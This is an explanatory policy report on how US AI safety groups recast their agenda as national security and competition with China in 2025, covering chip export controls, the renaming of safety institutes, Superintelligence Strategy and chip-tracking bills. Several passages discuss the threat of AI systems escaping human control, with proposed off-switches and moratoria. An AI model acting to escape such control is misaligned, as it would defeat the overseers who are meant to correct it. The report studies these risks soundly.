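# How AI safety advocates recast their agenda as national security and competition with China in 2025

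## The political turn of early 2025 and the older link between AI safety and chip controls

During 2025, some American AI safety organisations began to present their proposals as measures for national security and competition with China. AI safety here means work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, whether from catastrophic misuse (such as help with building a biological weapon) or from systems that escape human control. These organisations had spent the previous two years asking governments to regulate AI companies, but the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, wanted as little such regulation as possible. Several of them put more weight on export controls, government limits on selling a technology abroad, and on the argument that carelessness with AI would help China. Critics have since accused them of opportunism and of contributing to a dangerous race. Whether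 these accusations are fair depends partly on earlier events, because people close to the AI safety movement had already helped to design the American limits on chip sales to China in 2022.

### What safety organisations had asked for, and who paid

In 2023 and 2024, AI safety organisations mostly asked for domestic rules. They wanted companies to test powerful models before release and report the results to government, and they wanted public institutes with enough technical staff to run their own tests. They also hoped for international agreements. Some proposed requiring companies to have a licence to build the most advanced systems. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute, circulated a licensing plan meant to "constrain the proliferation" of such systems. He told recipients he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers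 of both parties, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023).

Governments met some of these requests. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and further meetings followed in Seoul and San Francisco the next year. Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute. President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the federal government. California's legislature passed SB 1047, the first American proposal to make companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

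Much of the money behind this work came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It is the largest funder linked to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and that came to see advanced AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. Politico traced the foundation's grants in Washington. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, received $55 million before its 2019 launch and $42 million in 2021. Together, the two grants made up nearly all its funding. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million a month later for biosecurity. In 2022, nearly $3 million went to the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit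 that pays the salaries of technology specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

CSET and RAND replied that the funder had no say over their findings, and Open Philanthropy said that many of its grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe. A grant to an institute is weak evidence of what any one person who worked there believed, which matters for the history of the chip controls.

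### From the revocation to the renamings

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it in one line among 78 revoked orders and memoranda. The document's purpose clause covers diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and the regulatory burden on business, but does not mention AI.

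On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, concluded that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer, which Coefficient Giving largely funds, presents the remark as one of a series of such arguments. Opponents of SB 1047 had warned in 2024 that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Opponents of safety organisations had therefore been using competition with China against them for some time before the organisations relied on it themselves in 2025.

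Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known statement of the new policy on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley meeting. He opened with "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," and said his subject was "AI opportunity". He later said, in a widely quoted line, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he also warned that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whom the regulation would benefit.

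In a less famous passage of the speech, Vance promised to protect American AI and chip technology from theft and misuse, to work with allies on extending those protections, and to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". Safety advocates could build on this, because although the administration had rejected safety as a reason to regulate American companies, it had accepted in the same speech that AI was dangerous in the wrong hands.

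The summit closed with a declaration in favour of open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy AI. Some sixty countries signed it, including China, but the United States and Britain did not, "apparently for contrary reasons", according to the Law Gazette. The US government gave no official explanation, though Vance's speech left little doubt about its view of regulation. The British government said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Downing Street denied following Trump, and that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with. Twycross (2025), a minister's letter to a member of the House of Lords in July,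 repeated the February reasons almost word for word.

Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new criminal misuse team shared with the Home Office. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Yet in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

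The word "security" caused some confusion here. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* explained that month that technical specialists usually use "AI security" to mean protecting a model from outside attack, such as hacking, data theft or tampering with its training data, while "AI safety" is a looser term that can cover anything from reliability to bias. The British government used "security" to mean preventing harms to the nation that people might cause with AI. It was less clear what would happen to the movement's other main worry, systems that escape control. Fuelle and Lang (2025), in *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, read the new name as a turn away from existential risks. Kyle (2025), writing to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days after Munich, gives some reason to doubt this. He cited the International AI Safety Report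 on the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and said the government must not ignore these risks. On paper at least, the institute's remit still included loss of control after bias was removed.

In February Axios reported that the administration planned to include the American institute's staff in mass dismissals of probationary federal employees. They had not been invited to Paris either. Axios could not establish whether officials had targeted the institute because it worked on AI safety or had chosen the people who were easiest to fire. The institute was new, so most of its employees were still on probation, and the same dismissals threatened more than half of the people running the government's programme to bring chip manufacturing back to America.

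On 3 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "For far too long," he said, "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." Yet many of the tasks listed in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) concern national security. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assess adversaries' AI systems for hidden backdoors, and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Testing for catastrophic misuse thus survived under the new name, though the list does not include loss of control. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards,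 welcomed the announcement as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

### How the 2022 chip controls worked

Chip export controls, the policy that gave safety organisations common ground with the new administration, were by then more than two years old. On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the chips that supply most of the world's compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. These restrictions covered the whole country, whereas earlier ones had mostly named particular Chinese companies.

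*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes how the rules worked at four levels, each closing a way around the previous one. The rules barred American firms from selling their best AI chips to anyone in China. Chinese firms might then design their own, so the rules also stopped factories anywhere in the world from manufacturing such designs for them. China might respond by building its own factories, so the rules cut off the American machines that advanced factories need. They also cut off the American components used in those machines, in case China tried to build the machines itself.

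The ban covered chips that performed at least 300 trillion operations per second and also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Officials used the second condition to target chips for training large AI models, which takes thousands of chips connected by fast links. A games console needs a powerful processor but no such links. Sellers could still apply for a licence, but the Commerce Department announced a "presumption of denial", which made the rule a ban in practice. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with slower links for the Chinese market. The department banned those too in October 2023.

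American law applied to foreign factories through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines, so a manufacturer in Taiwan that defied the rule would have risked losing its supply of equipment.

CSIS gave a military rationale for such a broad ban. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, but the centres kept obtaining them through shell companies. Beijing also had a policy of making civilian technology available to the military, so officials concluded that they could keep the chips from the military only by denying them to everyone in China.

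### Who was behind them

The fullest account of the policy's origins is The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), for which reporters spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials. Two bodies outside the administration did most of the early thinking. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended export controls on China in a 750-page report in 2021. CSET scholars Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-wrote reports calling on the United States and its allies to tighten control over the flow of chips and chipmaking equipment. By 2021 all three had joined the Biden administration, as had Chris McGuire, who had led research at the commission. They were told as early as the presidential transition to begin work on controls, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, backed them. Several former officials described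 Chhabra as a key architect of the policy.

Jason Matheny is this group's closest link to the AI safety movement. He studied existential risk at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute before becoming CSET's founding director. In 2020 he urged Congress to seek joint controls with allies on chipmaking equipment. He later oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, then became head of RAND. Politico called him a luminary of the effective altruist community.

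It is documented that an institute funded by Open Philanthropy argued for the controls, and that several of its people then held posts in which they could write them. Two further claims are inferences. The first is that fear of catastrophic AI was the motive. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) called longtermists "key players" in the decision. Longtermism, a philosophy with many adherents in effective altruism, gives great weight to the distant future and so to the risk of extinction. Transformer likewise attributes the controls partly to a belief that the first country to build human-level AI would gain irreversible dominance. But by Transformer's chronology, senior officials became much more concerned about that prospect after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the controls. That belief is also a reason to fear that China will build such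 AI first, which is different from fearing that people will lose control of it.

The second inference, that the controls would not have happened without these people, is hard to believe in its strong form. China hawks, who favour a hard line against Beijing on security, trade and technology, had been moving in the same direction for years. Trump's first administration restricted sales to the telecoms company Huawei in 2019 and extended the foreign direct product rule in 2020 to stop Taiwanese factories from supplying it. It also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Netherlands to withhold its most advanced chipmaking machines. McGuire told The Wire China that these moves had shown his colleagues "we had the regulatory tools". Biden's own instruction on economic and technological competition with China was to "go for the jugular". Republicans in Congress welcomed the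 controls but complained that they were too weak.

The two camps sometimes overlapped. Kevin Wolf, who with Martijn Rasser defended the scope and timing of the rules in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022), was a CSET fellow and had run export administration at the Commerce Department under Obama. Most likely, CSET's alumni supplied the technical design, and perhaps the focus on AI chips, for a campaign against Chinese chipmaking that Washington would have pursued in some form anyway.

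### Why compute suits both camps

AI models and the methods behind them cross borders easily, but chips have to be manufactured and shipped, and very few companies can make the best ones. The United States and its allies hold most of the important positions in the chip supply chain. The most advanced AI chips are American designs made with tools from allied countries, as Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (2023) explained, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that most of the world's AI compute was already in the United States.

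China hawks see chip controls as leverage over a rival's army and economy. People worried about catastrophe see compute as the one ingredient of advanced AI that a government can count. Limiting it keeps down the number of actors able to build the most dangerous systems, and an American lead might leave time for caution that a close race would not. Either camp could have used Alstott's phrase about constraining proliferation, which is borrowed from nuclear policy.

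China hawks want to restrict China's compute but don't object to American companies using as much as they like. Safety advocates wanted rules for those companies too, and both Biden's order and SB 1047 used the amount of computing power in a training run to decide which models to cover. By February 2025 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and Trump had revoked Biden's order. That month, Vance promised in Paris to keep American chips from adversaries. Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* reported that within days of his speech some safety groups were describing chip controls as safety policy.

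## What was recast, and what was dropped

"Recasting" can mean three things. An organisation may relabel a policy without changing its substance, for example by calling a safety audit a national security audit. It may promote a policy that serves both safety and security, such as protecting a company's models from theft, which keeps them from terrorists as well as Chinese intelligence. Or it may adopt a new aim, usually a larger American lead over China, which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has defended on safety grounds. A new aim is the biggest change because it can lead an organisation to support things it would not have proposed for the sake of safety, such as building data centres faster.

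Omission is harder to detect than recasting, because an organisation can stop pressing for a proposal without announcing it, even if it still thinks the proposal is good. Most documents that safety organisations produced in 2025 combine omission with at least one kind of recasting.

### Advice after the 2024 election

Some of this recasting was deliberate. Between Trump's victory in November 2024 and his inauguration, effective altruists were already advising one another to work with a Republican government by looking for policies that served both American interests and AI safety. Closer monitoring of the chip supply chain, for instance, would hinder smuggling to China and give officials experience they would later need to oversee AI. Registers of chips and identity checks on buyers seemed likely to succeed, while location checks built into the chips seemed possible but harder to win.

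The same advice was that limits on AI companies would probably fail, as would treaties concerned only with safety. Such a treaty would restrict American companies most, since they led the field, and would bring the United States no immediate benefit. An American-led coalition that controlled access to chips looked more realistic. On this view, new projects should at least avoid proposals plainly contrary to American security or economic interests, which meant leaving some ideas out as well as adopting new language.

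*Making a conservative case for alignment* came from AE Studio, a company that researches alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Its staff had been pitching ideas to Republican lawmakers for months before the election. They argued that preventing human extinction is conservative in the most basic sense, and that an AI system outside human control would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one would. They asked for government-funded alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which they preferred to "restrictive regulations", and their programme did not require slowing AI development.

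The argument depends on researchers finding alignment methods that make AI systems more capable as well as safer. The post conceded that Republicans would not tolerate methods that made the systems significantly less capable. If the useful methods turn out to reduce capability, this version of the conservative case has little to offer a government that wants to move quickly. AE Studio also had an interest in the outcome, as the post acknowledged, because it was already doing the kind of research it wanted the government to fund.

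### What advocates said after Paris

Vance's Paris speech prompted some of the earliest public examples. Varun Krovi ran the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a research nonprofit. He told Tech Brew that export controls on chips and federal support for American chip production would both improve safety and fit the administration's commitment to innovation. The safety case is plausible for export controls but weaker for domestic factories, which would reduce American dependence on Taiwan without making any AI system easier to control. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, kept the aim of preventing catastrophe and added a "strategic advantage over China".

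Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), changed his message less, and at most relabelled it. After the British government renamed its AI institute, he said "We can't be secure when AI is unsafe" in a press release by MacKenzie, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. He argued that the institute's work should continue whatever the government called it.

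### The three parts of "Superintelligence Strategy"

The most ambitious attempt to treat AI safety as national security was *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed a plan for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, that combined deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

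The argument for deterrence is that states have a reason to sabotage a rival that is close to building superintelligence. The rival could lose control of the system, which would endanger every country, or keep control and might then dominate everyone else. Other states could begin with spying and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres, and bomb them as a last resort. Large data centres are hard to protect, so each state should expect such attacks and hold back from building superintelligence. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep the standoff stable, it recommends building data centres far from cities, making clear which actions would provoke which response, and allowing inspections.

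Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips, the files that make up a trained model, and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would track AI chips much as they track enriched uranium. Competitiveness covers domestic chip manufacturing, military uses of AI and easier immigration for AI scientists.

The paper's deterrence plan would restrain an American project as much as a Chinese one, and the paper rejects a government "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence as likely to provoke attack. It also keeps the safety movement's central fear, loss of control, which Hendrycks and colleagues called "highly likely and the default" if a state handed AI research over to AI systems at full speed. But they dismissed a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger one, and relied instead on sabotage or the threat of it.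 Most of the nonproliferation part serves both safety and security, while much of the competitiveness part is a new aim.

### What the groups asked the White House for

In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and safety organisations replied in March. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI* used the same three parts as Hendrycks and colleagues, but for a more national purpose. Deterrence restrains all the great powers in the paper, whereas in the submission America and its allies deter "strategic competitors", partly with offensive cyber capabilities. The Action Fund also wrote that the country must "stay ahead in the race", and even suggested that the AI Safety Institute might concentrate on enforcing export controls. It still asked for stronger reporting requirements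 for developers of the most advanced models.

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, offers the clearest before-and-after comparison. Its *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) set out detailed proposals for Congress in June 2024. Nine months later, Jason Van Beek, who had spent 20 years on the staff of John Thune, by then the Senate majority leader, wrote to the Trump administration on the institute's behalf. His *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) put forward a noticeably different list of proposals.

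| Subject | June 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the most advanced models | A licence, with independent auditors able to block release | No such request |
| Liability | Developers of the most advanced systems pay for harm even if they took reasonable care | No such request |
| Oversight | A new central federal authority | Existing agencies, and perhaps an office in the National Security Council |
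| Systems that might escape control | Licensing and monitoring | A moratorium, and compulsory off-switches |
| Location checks on chips | For exported chips and for training advanced models in America | For chips that run the most dangerous models |
| Trade with China | Looser chip controls for demonstrably harmless uses | Export controls on the most dangerous models, including openly published ones |

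The submission dropped licensing, compulsory audits and strict liability, which had been central to the 2024 programme, but its moratorium went further than any of the earlier recommendations. Van Beek presented the moratorium as a way to "protect the presidency" from losing power to an uncontrolled AI system, an unusually bold relabelling. The submission also referred to "maintaining global dominance" and proposed a council of religious leaders to advise on AI.

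The institute may not have abandoned the proposals it left out, since a letter to a hostile administration is a poor place to ask for a new regulator. It also had not accepted every argument about China. In a talk that April, the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, criticised AI companies for portraying regulation as surrender to China (Brakel, 2025, *The White House AI Action Plan*).

The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington advocacy group, relabelled its proposals more plainly. Its first priority was third-party "national security audits" of advanced AI, which its *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025) said should be compulsory. Independent audits were a familiar safety proposal, and the group was open about why it wanted them. Its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) warned that a total loss of control over AI could kill millions of people. By contrast, the Institute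 for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) named denying advantages to adversaries as one of its three themes.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) sent 26 recommendations, arranged under national security, human flourishing and economic competitiveness. All three headings come from Trump's own executive order on AI. The content is a mixture:

- The AI Safety Institute would keep testing models for biological and cyber risks, and would also assess Chinese models such as DeepSeek's R1 to measure the American lead.
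- AI companies with government contracts would have to show that their models had safeguards against helping to make weapons of mass destruction.
- Intelligence agencies would help companies protect their models from foreign spies.
- Cloud companies would check more carefully who was renting their computing power.
- Whistleblowers would gain legal protection, and companies could report dangerous incidents in confidence.
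- Federal and local authorities would issue permits faster for data centres, power lines and chip factories.

Most of these serve both purposes. Faster permits are a new aim, which many people who worry about the pace of AI would oppose. Americans for Responsible Innovation left out a general legal duty to test models before release. The safeguards against weapons would apply only to companies that wanted federal business, and incident reporting would be voluntary.

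### One policy in full: checking where chips are

Location checks on exported chips are probably the best example of a policy with both a safety case and a security case. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The version in AGORA's database of AI legislation, *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gives the Commerce Department 180 days to require "location verification" on advanced chips before companies export them. A July draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to a year. It also changed the requirement that companies "outfit" chips with a mechanism to a requirement that a mechanism "secure" them, which may leave more room for methods outside the chip itself. A House committee later approved a revised bill 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

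According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the mechanism could be an inspection of the data centre, a statement by the company that owns the chips, or a signal from the chip. In the signal method, often called a ping, a server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a code that only it can produce. Neither message can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within four thousandths of a second of sending its message, the chip must be within 600 kilometres, which rules out China.

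A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a server to make the chip look further away, but cannot make it look closer. A slow reply proves little because the network may be congested. Using several servers in different places narrows down the location. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the error at tens to hundreds of kilometres, usually small enough to tell which country a chip is in. They expected that companies could add location checks to existing chips through a software update. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret code, and a chip that never replies might be in China or switched off.

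The security case for the bill is about smuggling. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, supported it as a way to detect and prevent the diversion of American chips to China. A company can buy chips lawfully in a third country, then quietly ship them to China. Regular checks would give officials a chance to notice.

The security and safety cases require different designs. For the security case, officials only need to check exported chips and establish roughly which country they are in. The safety case also requires checks in America, where most AI compute is, because people worried about catastrophe want to know who, anywhere in the world, holds enough compute to train a dangerous model. So in 2024 the Future of Life Institute wanted Congress to forbid training advanced models in America on chips without features for such checks. It also wanted to know whether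 a chip was working alongside many others, a sign of a large training run. It argued that with this information Washington could sell chips to China for harmless uses, though few China hawks want such sales.

The designs also differ in who would see the results. An American agency can enforce export controls on its own. An international agreement to limit AI would need checks that China also trusted, and China is unlikely to trust a device that lets the United States switch off Chinese computers. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that China would track its own chips to protect itself, as Russia tracks its nuclear material.

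The bill mostly follows the security design. Its most useful provision for safety would let the Commerce Department keep a record of each covered chip's location and user, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. The record would include only exported chips, so it could reveal a secret cluster in Malaysia but not a larger one in Texas.

Opponents doubt that even the limited version is wise. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued that the tracking feature could give hackers a way in. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America reported that Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could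 do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. By then the bill was one of three chip measures Congress was considering for the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to it. His was the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

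### Those who kept the old demands

Some advocates changed their language without arguing for an American lead in AI. In September 2025 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller spoke at the National Conservatism conference in Washington, which drew many Trump officials, and he published the text as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (Miller, 2025). He told his audience that superintelligence would ruin work, marriage and religion, and compared AI systems to immigrants crossing the country's "digital borders". But he called for an immediate worldwide end to the development of superintelligence, enforced by treaties, and rejected a race with China because both countries would be "racing off a cliff". Other researchers continued to favour an internationally coordinated halt, and considered an American national project to win the race unacceptably dangerous.

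Support for domestic rules also continued among the groups that had adopted the security case. The political committees that Carson helped launch in late 2025 backed both export controls and regulation of AI companies.

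## The charge of opportunism

Critics have called this change opportunistic, but they mean two different things. Some share the movement's worries about AI and think talking like Republicans would fail and leave safety organisations with less influence. Others oppose AI regulation and say the talk of China hides what these organisations really want. The two accusations need different evidence, because an organisation can be sincere and still choose bad tactics.

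### Leicht's case that it would backfire

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, made the tactical argument in two essays in 2025. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, he recalled that in 2023 politicians knew little about AI and admitted it. An adviser could stress national security to a conservative and the power of big technology companies to a liberal. By 2025 politicians had formed opinions, and a quick search would show which side an expert had taken over SB 1047. An official who heard about "AI security" from a well-known advocate of "AI safety" would ask what the difference was, and Leicht wrote that the answer "cannot be 'security sounds great to Republicans'".

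He concluded that only a real change of programme would persuade anyone, because political fit "has to be bought". He asked which of their 2023 recommendations safety advocates would give up, and observed that adding hawkish export controls and secure data centres to the old list had not removed the movement's political baggage. Some groups did drop recommendations. The Future of Life Institute, for example, left licensing and strict liability out of its March 2025 submission. But it did not advertise the omission, so officials are unlikely to have noticed it or given the institute credit.

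In *The Real Sycophancy Problem*, Leicht argued that an organisation that changes its language just after an election risks its reputation for neutral expertise and starts to look like another lobby. To convince Republicans, it has to make commitments that Democrats dislike, and Democrats will hold those commitments against it when they return to power. He thought the most likely outcome was also the worst, with Republicans unpersuaded and Democrats rejecting the organisations as too right-wing.

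One answer is that only this administration matters if AI transforms the world before January 2029. Leicht acknowledged that many people in the field thought this might happen, but replied that governments would still have much to decide after powerful systems arrived, unless AI began to improve itself very rapidly. He conceded that anyone who expected such rapid self-improvement might be justified in dismissing most of his argument.

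Leicht also worried that policy organisations eager to please would drop research on ideas that only the present Congress would reject, when they should discard just those that no Congress would ever pass. Among the subjects that fitted the administration badly, he listed less adversarial treaties with China, extensive oversight of AI companies and work on liability. This is the hardest of his claims to check, because he named no abandoned project, and an organisation that leaves liability out of a letter to Trump may still be studying it.

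He made an exception for organisations that had long taken a hard line on Chinese competition or warned against overregulation, and he thought they should make the most of that record. The exception would cover people who had argued for chip controls since before 2022, but not a group that had campaigned for licensing and turned to competition with China after the election. In a footnote, he added that some organisations were closer to Republicans but had posed as Democrats under Biden, and that this earlier opportunism now made them hard to believe.

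### What opponents said about motives

Nvidia used the word "doomer", a mostly hostile label for people who think AI could cause human extinction, to criticize limits on chip sales. In 2025 it was fighting the GAIN AI Act, a bill to put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. It likened the bill to Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that the Trump administration scrapped before companies had to comply. Nvidia said the rule was "based on doomer science fiction". Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much* also quotes the company's complaint about "pundits feeding fake news to Congress about chip supply".

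The quoted statements contain no evidence about what any supporter of the bill believed. Nvidia also had a commercial interest, since it wanted to keep selling to China. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) told Transformer, for *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, that he suspected the company opposed the bill only out of self-interest. He advised taking its claims "with a grain of salt" because it had earlier denied that smugglers were getting its chips into China. Nvidia's interest is a reason to check its claims about supply, but it does not make them false.

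In November 2025, Sacks made the broader accusation that Americans distrusted AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy effective altruists had spent $1 billion persuading them to. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI catastrophe. Weiss-Blatt attributes much of their money to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought the benefits of AI outweighed its harms.

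Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders of both parties recognised. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, said that the groups were more fragmented than Sacks suggested, and that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers that most concern the donors. His second point is a good reply to the poll, because a campaign about extinction is unlikely to have made people worry about cheating. There is better evidence that the funding is concentrated than that it changed public opinion. Sacks was complaining about the groups' support for regulation, which they had never hidden, so even if he was right, he had not shown that their concern about China was a disguise.

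The conservative press came closer to that charge. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican who introduced the GAIN AI Act, had hosted a fellow from the Horizon Institute. Two other fellows had worked on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the other at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Horizon's co-founder and a senior director had worked at CSET, whose founder, Jason Matheny, had once sat on Horizon's advisory board. The Examiner also quoted Matheny telling a meeting at RAND in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls".

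Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on policies in which their funder had a stake. Horizon answered that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices direct the fellows' work. A source close to Horizon said that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism, and that several had published criticism of its apocalyptic arguments. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether its fellow had helped shape the bill. The article therefore shows only that the fellow had an opportunity to influence the bill.

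Matheny made his remark while Biden was president, which also makes it harder to argue that people close to the safety movement took up chip controls to please Trump.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act is a good test of both accusations, because its supporters in the safety movement argued for it largely in terms of competition. Banks introduced it in August 2025. That spring the administration had banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fall just below the export limits, then allowed them again a few months later. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told Transformer that the bill was "America First, for AI".

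The GAIN AI Act gave American buyers a right of first refusal. Suppose Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 H20s to a Chinese cloud company. According to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025), the Senate's version would first require Nvidia to give public notice and let American buyers take the chips instead. To get an export licence, Nvidia would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for those chips and could not reasonably foresee the sale causing one in the next 12 months. It could not offer the Chinese company a better price than it offered Americans. If no American buyer wanted the chips, the sale could go ahead. The rule covered sales to about two dozen "countries of concern" and did not apply to sales to American allies.

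In September, Brad Carson, ARI's president, and Oren Cass of the conservative group American Compass urged senators to keep the bill in the annual defence act. In their letter (ARI, 2025), they called computing power the "jet fuel" of AI and said that in late 2024 buyers had booked Nvidia's newest line, Blackwell, about a year ahead. In a separate statement quoted by Gizmodo, Carson argued that the United States could not use exported chips to speed up its own research and economic growth.

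That is only true if chips are scarce, and the evidence was mixed. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August that "everything's sold out", although the company later distinguished between buying chips and renting them through the cloud. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) told Transformer that demand for Nvidia's chips had exceeded supply since 2022. But a White House science official said in July that there were more than enough chips, and Microsoft's finance chief said her company was short of space and power, not processors. Nvidia maintained that H20 sales took nothing from American customers. McGrail answered that H20s use the same components and factories as Blackwell chips, so Nvidia could make more Blackwells for Americans instead.

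Carson and Cass also argued that if Nvidia was right about supply, the bill would cost it nothing, because it could fill every American order and then export as before. Brookings countered that a Chinese buyer who knows an American can step in at the last minute will offer less, even if no American ever does. Brookings also objected that "backlog" was vague, which would let regulators second-guess honest forecasts in hindsight.

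The bill was only weakly connected with AI safety. Carson and Cass did not mention catastrophic misuse or loss of control. If chips were as scarce as they said, the bill would move some from Chinese companies to American ones without reducing the number in use. Carson wanted this because it would speed up American research. Someone who fears that AI is advancing too quickly would need another reason to support it, such as a belief that American companies are more careful or that a longer lead would let them slow down. The right of first refusal was also a weak way to limit the spread of dangerous systems, since China could buy any chips that Americans did not. Another passage, which declared a policy of refusing licences for the most powerful chips, suited that purpose better.

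In ARI's defence, it still supported domestic rules, and a joint letter with a conservative group can include only what both signatories accept. But Carson made the same argument when he spoke for ARI alone.

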